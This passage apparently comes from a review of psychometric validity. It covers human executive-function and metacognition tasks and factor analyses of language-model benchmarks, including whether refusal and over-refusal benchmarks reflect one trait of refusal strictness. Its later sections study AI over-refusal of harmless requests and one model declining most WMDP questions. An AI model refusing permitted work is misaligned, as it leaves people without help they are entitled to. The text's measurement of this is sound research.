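*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes one reason for these weak correlations. Experimental psychologists want an effect that nearly everyone shows to about the same degree. The Stroop effect is a good example, and every attempt to reproduce it succeeded in a large project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories. But researchers can't use a task to rank people if it affects them all alike.

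Hedge and colleagues tested two groups of about 50 students twice, three weeks apart. In the first group, the typical error in a person's Stroop score (how many milliseconds the conflicting word slowed them down) was 21 milliseconds. The typical error was only 15 milliseconds on the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows. Yet the flanker score was less reliable (0.40, compared with 0.60 for the Stroop score) because people differed less on it. These figures imply that people's true scores had a standard deviation of roughly 12 milliseconds on the flanker task and 26 on the Stroop task.

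Subtracting one response time from another makes the problem worse, because it removes a person's general speed, which is where people differ most. On the flanker task, response times had reliabilities of 0.74 without conflict and 0.66 with it, but the difference between them had a reliability of 0.40. In an extreme case, people consistently recognised a large letter faster than the small letters it was made of, but the size of this advantage had a retest reliability of zero.

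The Stroop task is much more reliable than the worst of these tests. Its reliability was 0.66 in the second group and 0.72 in the study by Miyake and colleagues, though only 0.20 in the version Demeyer and colleagues used. Researchers can also design more reliable tasks. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) describes versions that push people to process the conflicting information and rank them reliably in under 100 trials.

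Noise doesn't fully explain the low correlations between tasks. Hedge and colleagues corrected their correlations for unreliability, while warning that the results were only illustrative. The correlation between two tasks that require people to stop an action rose from 0.52 to 0.90, so these tasks may well measure one ability. The correlation between one of the stopping tasks and the Stroop task, in which people must ignore a distracting word, went from −0.06 to −0.11. If this is right, stopping an action and ignoring a distracting word are different abilities that psychologists have put under one name. The division may be even finer, since *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* (2021) reports no detectable correlation in how strongly conflict affected people on two versions of the same task, one that mixed the trial types and one that put them in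 separate blocks.

### Tasks and questionnaires

Psychologists also measure self-control by asking people about it. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) recruited 522 people online and gave them 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires, which produced 193 scores. Some measures covered impulsivity and other aspects of self-regulation, and others were from well outside it, so that the researchers could use the data to find where the construct ended.

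Eisenberg and colleagues found that task scores could not predict questionnaire scores, or vice versa, even where both were supposed to measure the same trait. The two kinds of score were so weakly related that the researchers analysed them separately, finding five factors among the tasks and twelve among the questionnaires. They call the assumption that measures with the same label capture the same trait a widespread jingle fallacy. The questionnaires also had better retest reliability, averaging 0.80 compared with 0.45 for the tasks.

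Poor reliability can't fully account for the gap, because factor scores that combined many tasks were much more reliable but still predicted little. On average, the task factors explained about 1 percent of the variation in outcomes such as drinking, obesity and income, while the questionnaire factors explained about 10 percent. But the questionnaires had an unfair advantage because people also reported the outcomes themselves. Someone may call themselves impulsive because they drink heavily.

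The wide choice of tasks also affected the result for inhibition. The time people needed to stop an action loaded on the same factor as the time they needed to perceive a stimulus and press a key. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that a study without those basic measures of speed would probably have found a distinct "response inhibition" factor. Miyake's nine tasks could not have revealed this overlap, because all nine tested executive function.

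### Does metacognition carry over between tasks?

Research on metacognition in people mostly studies one part of it, confidence in an answer just given. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well that confidence separates a person's correct answers from their wrong ones. It differs from average confidence, since someone who is 90 percent sure of every answer has high average confidence but no metacognitive sensitivity.

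Sensitivity tends to be higher when people are better at the task itself, so two tests of it can correlate because the same people do well on both tasks. To avoid this, researchers often calculate metacognitive efficiency, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. Here d′ measures how well a person tells the two possible answers apart, and meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings if their confidence added no noise. A person with a d′ of 2.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an efficiency of 0.75.

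In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues gave 181 young adults four tasks with 40 two-choice questions each. In three of the tasks, participants remembered word pairs, answered general-knowledge questions, and judged which of two circles held more dots. The fourth tested executive function by having them add up the digits in a briefly shown string while remembering its letters. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The table shows how metacognitive efficiency correlated across tasks under two methods of estimation.

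| Pair of tasks | Estimated jointly for the whole group | Estimated person by person |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Word pairs and executive function | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Dots and executive function | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| General knowledge and executive function | 0.41 | 0.12 |

With the joint method, which allows for the uncertainty in each person's score, every correlation except the first is distinguishable from zero. The highest is between dots and general knowledge, even though performance on those two tasks did not correlate. Mazancieux and colleagues conclude that people draw on a shared metacognitive resource and on others specific to each kind of task.

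The two columns differ greatly, and the conclusion depends on the first. If the joint estimates are correct, the ordinary formula for measurement error implies that the person-by-person scores have reliabilities of roughly 0.1 to 0.4, which is plausible with only 40 questions per task. The joint method recovered the true correlations better in simulations, but Mazancieux and colleagues based the simulated data on estimates from their own experiment. They also chose this analysis after preregistering a different one.

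Other studies give less support for a strong general ability. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* (2022) tested 473 people on two tasks. Metacognitive efficiency correlated only 0.09 across the tasks, while overall confidence correlated 0.52. Part of that difference may be due to noise, since confidence is easier to measure than efficiency. Still, a test score that mixes the two could make metacognition look general when only overall confidence carries over between tasks.

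According to Mazancieux and colleagues, a 2018 meta-analysis by Marion Rouault and colleagues found that metacognitive sensitivity correlated across different perceptual tasks, such as visual and auditory ones, but that the evidence for a correlation between perceptual and memory tasks was equivocal. Individual studies mostly fit that pattern. Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, found a strong correlation between two visual tasks. *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.57 between two tasks involving movement and −0.17 between a visual and a memory task, though the samples were small (30 and 24 people respectively). Metacognitive sensitivity probably does generalise between similar tasks, but it is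 still unclear whether it generalises between dissimilar ones.

Questionnaires are also an unreliable way to measure metacognitive monitoring. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025), people who rated their own monitoring highly tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on a reasoning test.

### Metacognition, executive function and general intelligence

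*Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function* (2020) offers the most direct comparison of the two abilities, in people from childhood to older age. A reasoning test, a memory-span test and the Tower of London (a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi) loaded on one factor, response times on a conflict task loaded on a second, and metacognitive efficiency loaded on a third. Over 99 percent of the variation in metacognitive efficiency was unrelated to the other tests.

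The study had only one measure of metacognition, so what looks like excellent discriminant validity could be measurement error. Variation that a score shares with nothing else may reflect a separate ability or error, and only a second test of metacognition could tell them apart. Error is a serious possibility because Rahnev (2025) examined 17 measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and found that all gave consistent scores within a session but most had poor retest reliability. Efficiency is also designed to be independent of task performance, which itself makes a low correlation with other ability tests more likely.

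Executive function is harder to separate from general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who have looked for the same pattern in language models, say the general factor behind it accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in test scores in typical human samples. Two tests that each owe that much of their variation to the general factor would correlate 0.40 to 0.50 through it alone. Ordinary intelligence tests therefore correlate more strongly with one another than Miyake's executive tasks did, even when those tasks were meant to measure the same function. According to *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* (2023), some theorists consider executive control the main source of general ability. If they are right, a test of executive function should correlate strongly with other mental tests, so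 it shouldn't be judged on discriminant validity.

The AI taxonomies disagree about whether planning is an executive function or a form of reasoning. In these human data, the Tower of London, a standard planning test, loaded on the same factor as a standard reasoning test, so neither placement is clearly wrong.

### From people to machines

A benchmark named after a psychological construct is subject to the same problems as the construct. In adults, the evidence for updating as an ability is fairly good, and the evidence for shifting is somewhat weaker. Researchers have struggled to find a construct of "inhibitory control" in human tests, so a model's low score on one inhibitory control task is weak grounds for expecting a low score on another.

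When people differ little from one another, the plan to rank AI systems by the percentage of humans they outperform can also exaggerate differences between systems. In the study by Demeyer and colleagues, students got 12 percent of the letters wrong on average in the letter-memory task, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If those scores followed a normal distribution, a system with 6 percent errors would outperform about 84 percent of the students, and one with 18 percent errors would outperform only about 16 percent. The two systems would look very different on a cognitive profile, although both would recall more than 80 percent of the letters correctly.

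Even a well-established human structure might not carry over to AI models, because factor analysis describes how the members of a particular group differ. Karr and colleagues found different structures at different ages. In *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* (2022), the tasks for inhibition, shifting and working memory did not form separate factors in either species. An ability that everyone has to the same degree produces no factor, however important it is. If some developers trained their models to report confidence accurately and others did not, a metacognition factor could appear among language models even if people had none.

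## Why do benchmark scores rise and fall together across models?

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all of them. Psychologists call this pattern, which also appears in human test scores, a positive manifold. It is stronger in language models. What the pattern means for taxonomies depends on its cause, which could be model size, similarity between benchmarks, training data, a real general ability, or some combination of these.

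### The evidence for a general factor

The first factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three abilities rather than one. It analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variation, and the researchers named them comprehension (33 percent), language modelling (predicting the next word of a text, 31 percent) and reasoning (17 percent).

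The small sample and poor fit make this structure tentative, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The factor names are also debatable. The tasks that loaded highest on the reasoning factor were TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Two tests of deductive reasoning loaded only 0.40 and 0.28 on it.

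The language-modelling factor has better support. Three of its four main tasks share a scoring rule, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. But models trained to follow instructions scored lower on this factor (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). If a training choice improves one ability and harms another, the two are probably separate.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities (reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge). They analysed the scores of 591 language models from a public leaderboard. The four abilities did not appear in the results, and the statistical model that included them gave negative variances, which are impossible, for two of the four.

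All 12 tests correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The factor model that fit had a general factor for all the tests and one smaller factor for reading and knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation. Omega hierarchical, the general factor's share of the variation in the total score, was 0.94, while the usual figure for people is in the mid to high 0.80s.

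Ilić and Gignac named this factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests covered a narrow range, with nothing on spatial ability. They also thought the scores might reflect achievement, meaning knowledge and skills that models learned in training, rather than an ability to solve new kinds of problems.

The tests were alike, since nine of the 12 came from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU. Their subject labels were also a poor guide to which tests correlated. Two sets of elementary mathematics questions from that exam correlated only 0.35 with each other, the lowest figure in the study, but they correlated 0.68 and 0.59 with a test of health knowledge.

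Newer models show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. They conclude that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and give this as one reason for NeuroCognition, a new benchmark that adapts three tests from neuropsychology.

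Percentages like these are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the number of tests. If p tests all correlate r with one another, their first principal component accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.45, which is typical of human test scores, the general factor explains 59 percent of the variance in four tests but 48 percent in 20. Four unrelated tests would still give 25 percent. A general factor from a handful of benchmarks can therefore look stronger than one from a long intelligence test even when the correlations are the same.

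### Has the general factor weakened?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when developers were all making models larger and training them on more data. It then weakened as they began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before answering.

The dataset has 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but 58 percent of the scores are missing. The main analyses use the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, or the 22 with complete scores on four. The first component accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores on the five benchmarks and 93 percent on the four. The table shows the four-benchmark results by period.

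| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

These samples are too small to show a decline. A correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 among seven models has an interval of −0.05 to 0.96. An average of six correlations is somewhat more precise than a single one, but all six come from the same few models. Krakauer accepts that the figure for the last period is only descriptive. On five benchmarks, though, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 percent between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer treats this drop as a real divergence in how developers build models.

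Ceiling effects could also explain the fall, since average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between those two periods and left models less room to differ on the easier benchmarks.

Newer models tend to score higher on every benchmark, and Krakauer found that release date alone accounts for between 47 and 72 percent of the variation in each benchmark's scores. Removing this trend reduced the share of variance explained by the first component on five benchmarks from 90 to 77 percent, but every correlation between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. Progress over time therefore makes the general factor look stronger than it is among models of the same age, but doesn't fully account for it.

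When Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence of trade-offs, such as knowledge at the expense of coding, but the procedure itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its own average on some benchmarks then has to be below it on others. For five benchmarks that vary equally, this forces the average correlation to −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found.

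The scores with the time trend removed give better evidence of grouping. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, correlated 0.90 with a set of short programming tasks. Competition mathematics correlated 0.86 with graduate-level science questions, while GSM8K correlated only 0.47 with the science questions. Krakauer calls the two groups "execution" and "reasoning", but they are also the easier and the harder benchmarks. Easy tests mainly separate weak models from average ones, and hard tests mainly separate average models from strong ones, so tests of similar difficulty can form a group even if they measure different abilities.

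### Model size and training compute

Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary correlates with running speed because both improve with age. Scale could have the same effect on language models. Larger models with more training do better on most tasks, so any sample of large and small models will show positive correlations, even between abilities that have nothing else in common.

Model size explains only part of why scores rise and fall together. Among the 4,395 models that Kearns analysed, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the variation in scores on each of 19 tasks. If size were the only link between tasks, no two should correlate above about 0.52. The average correlation was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and their general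 factor, with the biggest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

Parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it ignores how much data a model learned from. Training compute, the total number of calculations in training, reflects both model size and the amount of data. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined how compute relates to benchmark scores in 77 models from 21 families. The first principal component of the scores accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 percent. The paper describes the first as general capability, the second as reasoning (with an emphasis on mathematics and code), and the third as programming.

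Ruan and colleagues propose that every model family draws on these same capabilities but converts compute into them at its own rate:

S = θ × log C + ν

Here S is a model's level on a capability and C is its training compute. The slope θ and the starting point ν are the same for every model in a family but differ between families. The capabilities then predict performance on a new task through an S-shaped curve, which flattens out near 0 and 100 percent:

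log(score / (1 − score)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

For the first component, compute accounted for over 90 percent of the variation within a model family. This supports scale as a common cause, although a good fit is easy to achieve when families average fewer than four models and the equation has two adjustable numbers for each family. The result also doesn't explain why some families get more from their compute than others. Better training data or training methods are possible explanations, and either could raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

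Whether to control for scale depends on the question. If a larger model reasons better because it is larger, it still reasons better, and removing the effect of size removes part of the ability. But an evaluator who wants to know whether reasoning and metacognition are separate needs to compare models of similar scale. Otherwise the two will correlate because both improve with scale, just as vocabulary and running speed correlate in children because both improve with age.

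### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns tried to combine the strengths of factor analysis and scaling laws. Standard factor models ignore size, while the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use are linked to scale but don't separate ability from error. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" has three steps:

1. It transforms each score so that floors and ceilings matter less. Apart from some scaling constants, the formula is log((score − guessing rate) / (1 − score)). With four answer options, scores of 62.5, 85 and 95 percent become 0, 1.39 and 2.64. Going from 85 to 95 percent therefore counts almost as much as going from 62.5 to 85 percent.
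2. Size predicts capabilities. A model's level on each capability is a weight multiplied by the logarithm of its parameter count, plus a remainder. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in capability.
3. Capabilities predict the transformed scores through loadings, plus error. Two equally capable models can therefore still get different scores on a task.

Kearns fitted this model with five capabilities and compared it with simpler versions. In the table, lower values are better for both RMSEA, which measures how badly a version reproduces the correlations in the data, and AIC, which balances fit against complexity.

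| Version | RMSEA | AIC | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size ignored | 0.088 | not comparable | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed scores, size ignored | 0.062 | 222,038 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed scores, size included | 0.068 | 218,743 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The table doesn't support Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor in the raw scores is an illusion that stands in for model size. The dominant factor split in two when Kearns transformed the scores, and adding size afterwards barely changed the shares. Floors and ceilings therefore seem to have contributed more to the dominant factor than size did. The split also doesn't rule out a general ability, because Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, and the three largest all increase with size.

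The fit results are mixed as well. Including size improved the AIC considerably, which shows that size carries information about scores. But it made the RMSEA slightly worse, perhaps because size also affects some tasks in ways that the five capabilities don't capture.

Of the three largest capability factors, the first covers counting and simple parsing, the second covers sarcasm and judgements about causes, and the third covers keeping track of several steps. Each starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before, so these factors too may partly reflect task difficulty.

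Kearns also tested how well the capabilities predict new results. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted their relationship to the lowest 80 percent of scores on the remaining task, and used the fit to predict the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model and 1.473 for principal components of the kind Ruan and colleagues use. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, about the timing of events, accounts for roughly 70 percent of that difference. Without it, the averages would be about 0.89 and 0.99.

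Parameter count alone had an average error of 3.561, making it a much worse predictor of a model's performance on a new benchmark than the model's scores on other benchmarks. This is further evidence that scores on different benchmarks reflect a common factor besides size, although that factor might be training quality rather than a general ability.

### Training data, general ability and the choice of benchmarks

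Correlations between benchmark scores have to come from differences between models, such as some developers using more text or cleaner text. Internet text covers most subjects, so these differences would affect scores in history, law and arithmetic together. Krakauer suggests that shared training data could cause the correlations, since developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, but material that every model has learned from cannot make one model better than another. Developers who tune their models for popular benchmarks may strengthen the correlations if they tune for many at once.

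A general ability would produce positive correlations between benchmark scores, but the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that such correlations can arise without one. Suppose each test draws on a random 73 percent of many small, independent skills. Any two tests will share about 73 percent of their skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found. Abilities may also help each other develop, as when better reading makes it easier to learn facts. Factor analysis can't distinguish these explanations because they can all produce the same correlations.

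Another possibility is that the single factor mostly reflects which benchmarks exist. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reviewed the benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and found substantial gaps in their coverage of abilities such as metacognition, cognitive flexibility and social reasoning. If a set of benchmarks has no tests of metacognition, no metacognition factor can appear, however distinct the ability is.

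This objection applies to every study described so far, but it doesn't show that new kinds of test would behave differently. Early evidence from Haznitrama and colleagues suggests they may not. Across ten models, the average score on their neuropsychological tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks.

The strength of the general factor also seems to depend on the type of task. *DEPART* (2026) compares models across many languages and divides the variation in their accuracy by source. On language-understanding benchmarks, 66.7 percent of the variation came from some models being better overall. On reasoning benchmarks, only about 11 percent did, while 46.3 percent came from different models doing well on different benchmarks.

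The second figure may overstate how specialised the models are. If models rank in the same order on two benchmarks, but their scores span 50 points on one and 10 on the other, this method counts the difference in spread as specialisation, even though the two sets of scores could correlate perfectly.

### What a large first factor leaves open

Parallel analysis, which compares eigenvalues with those from random data, supported only one factor in the studies by Krakauer, by Haznitrama and colleagues, and by Ilić and Gignac. This is weak evidence against smaller factors, because a large first factor leaves little variation for a second. In Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, a second factor could not have passed, because it needed an eigenvalue above 1.48 and all the eigenvalues after the first added up to only about 0.53. With ten benchmarks, 156 models and a first factor that explains 75 percent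 of the variation, the other nine eigenvalues add up to about 2.5, and a second factor would need roughly 1.3, more than half of that total.

Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis pointed to a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted their data poorly, scoring 0.814 on an index where they required 0.95. To get an acceptable fit, they had to include the smaller factor for reading and knowledge and add some links between individual tests.

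Even when a general factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, models with the same general ability can differ substantially on a single benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has a loading of 0.87 on the general factor and a reliability of 0.95. The general factor accounts for 76 percent of the variance in its scores, measurement error for 5 percent, and factors specific to the benchmark for the other 19 percent. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the benchmark-specific part has a standard deviation of about 9. Two models with the same general ability would then differ by about 10 points on average, even without measurement error.

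Variance specific to one benchmark could come from the benchmark's format or subject matter, so it is not evidence of a faculty. It may also have no simple structure. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), the first component accounted for 80 percent of the variation in 14 models' results on 950 metrics. The remaining variation was about three times the typical measurement error, too large to be just noise, but it was spread across many small components rather than concentrated in one clear second ability.

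A component that explains little of the variation in benchmark scores can still matter in practice. In the study by Ruan and colleagues, the second and third components together accounted for only about 17 percent of that variation. But when the researchers used weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, they identified programming ability, the main contributor to the third component, as the driver of performance on agent tasks.

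## Do benchmarks with different names measure different things?

Desai and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether two benchmarks with the same kind of name rank the models more alike than two with different names. This approach starts from the benchmarks' names, whereas factor analysis looks for groups in the scores. On average, the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" made no difference. Several safety labels covered benchmarks whose rankings barely agreed. The clearest separation was between refusal and over-refusal, but it may come from a single trait scored in opposite directions.

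### From names to labels

Benchmark designers describe their targets in their own words, so the researchers first had to decide which names meant the same thing. For each benchmark, they took a short phrase describing its target from the paper that introduced it. They used HELM's categories where these existed and grouped the remaining benchmarks by similarity. For example, they grouped a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" under safety detection.

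Dropping eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings left 48. Of these, 17 had capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarization) and 31 had safety labels (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy or unsafe behaviour). Some labels are very broad. "Reasoning" covers school mathematics, law-school logic puzzles, everyday common sense, and deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. "Unsafe behaviour" covers a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and a test of whether models flatter the user.

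For every pair of benchmarks, the researchers calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. They then averaged the correlations separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels.

They also compared one shared trait with two separate traits at the item level, using the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items. The table shows the average gain in AUC from using separate traits. A gain near zero means that one trait is enough.

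| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| One unsafe behaviour, one capability | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

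### Reasoning and knowledge

Excluding summarization, pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly on average than pairs with different labels. The difference between the averages rounded to 0.00. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, these benchmarks show convergent validity without discriminant validity.

The item-level results mostly agree. Pairs of reasoning benchmarks gained slightly more from separate traits (0.016) than pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark (0.011), so the reasoning benchmarks don't form a distinct group. Pairs of knowledge benchmarks, however, gained almost nothing (0.002). Desai and colleagues conclude that the two concepts are not distinguishable, but the 0.002 result is compatible with a small knowledge factor. That result could also be a method effect, because all four knowledge benchmarks in the item-level analysis are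 multiple-choice, while the reasoning benchmarks mix multiple-choice questions with written answers.

Summarization was the only capability that appeared distinct from the others. But only two benchmarks had this label, and both are scored with ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of consecutive words that a model's summary shares with a reference summary. None of the other 46 benchmarks uses this rule, so summarization may have appeared distinct only because of how it was scored. To find out, researchers would need a summarization test with a different scoring rule.

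The researchers list as a limitation that they did not remove general ability before comparing labels. A general factor raises all the correlations, but it doesn't by itself hide a difference between labels, as the earlier bifactor example showed. An average difference of zero therefore suggests that these labels either add little or divide the benchmarks in the wrong places.

The wide range of models, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters among the open ones, also made the results more likely to show a single general ability. Reasoning and knowledge might separate more among models of similar strength.

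### Safety labels with little in common

Benchmarks with the same safety label agreed much less than those with the same capability label, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. The item-level results show the same difference, with an average gain of 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label.

Part of the explanation is that benchmarks with the same label can test quite different things. One of the three safety-detection benchmarks tests whether models recognise rude or disrespectful online comments, and another tests whether they can classify unsafe content. A model could easily be good at one and poor at the other. The bias results may also reflect the instructions used. Two of the bias benchmarks assess whether a model treats groups differently when the context calls for it, but Desai and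 colleagues told models to answer them as though nobody had revealed any protected characteristics.

Some safety concepts may also be composites whose parts have no reason to correlate. The researchers cite the Apgar score, which doctors calculate for newborns by adding up scores for five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. The total can be useful even if two of the signs correlate weakly, because it is meant to cover several things that can go wrong. Privacy could be a concept of this kind. One of the two privacy benchmarks compares a model's judgements of how sensitive information is with people's, and the other checks whether the model reveals email addresses. An evaluator may want both, but averaging them would hide which problem a model has.

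Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. This fits an earlier paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow their general capability. The paper warned that developers could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

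In the newer study, however, the average absolute correlation for these four labels was only 0.04 higher with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. The item-level figures are more striking, because a single trait predicted answers to an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark about as well as it predicted answers to two capability benchmarks.

More capable models tend to look less safe on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. On WMDP, for example, they get worse safety scores because the test asks about biological, chemical and cyber weapons and counts correct answers as less safe. *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks by the American research institute Ai2, found a correlation of −0.89 between safety scores on WMDP and general reasoning.

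If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that knows about weapons but declines to discuss them can also get as good a safety score on WMDP as a model that knows nothing about them. Desai and colleagues scored refusals this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions they asked.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Higher scores mean better behaviour on both, and the average correlation between them was −0.42, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark also gained more from separate traits (0.062) than pairs with any other combination of labels.

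Desai and colleagues present this as a notable exception to the overlap among concepts, but their item-level test can't distinguish two separate traits from a single trait that raises some scores and lowers others. Suppose a cautious AI model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 40 percent of harmless ones, which gives it scores of 90 and 60. A permissive one refuses 60 percent and 10 percent, for scores of 60 and 90. In the shared-trait model, more of the trait always means higher scores, so it has to treat the two AI models as equal and predict 75 for all four scores. Yet a single trait, willingness to refuse, explains all four. The researchers don't describe reversing the over-refusal scores, although they did reverse scores for the benchmarks that ran opposite to capability.

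A larger study supports the single trait. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 with complete scores. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, correlated 0.89. Both correlated negatively with an over-refusal benchmark (between −0.67 and −0.77), and all three loaded on a factor the researchers call refusal strictness. The average correlation among the three benchmarks was −0.18, but rose to 0.78 when the researchers reversed the over-refusal score.

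If strictness were the only difference between models, an evaluator could learn nothing from an over-refusal score that a refusal score hadn't already revealed. But models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, the source of the d′ measure used in research on human metacognition, separates this discernment from strictness:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

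c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests a model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower c means it tends to refuse more.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, calculated both numbers for 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). The average c was 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and the difference went the same way in every model. At a typical d′ of 2.4, this means a model that is prompted to refuse turns down 82 percent of harmful requests instead of 74 percent, and 7 percent of harmless ones instead of 4 percent.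 The prompts had much less effect on d′. The models differed greatly in both numbers, although the three proprietary models responded to only about 30 requests for each prompt.

Better discernment raises both the refusal score and the over-refusal score, while more willingness to refuse raises the refusal score and lowers the over-refusal score. A negative correlation between the two scores therefore suggests that models differ more in willingness than in discernment. Both scores are useful, but neither corresponds to a single trait, because each depends on both willingness to refuse, which is a propensity, and discernment, which is closer to an ability.

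Models' refusal of harmful requests also varies by type of request, which a single score doesn't show. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 81 models to HarmBench, which contains direct harmful requests, harmful requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Three correlated traits, one for each type of request, predicted held-out answers better than a single trait. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated only 0.45 with the direct trait and 0.60 with the contextual one. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends mostly on whether it memorised them, which has little to do with recognising harm. When they removed the copyright requests, two traits still predicted answers slightly better than one.

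### The effect of the scoring format
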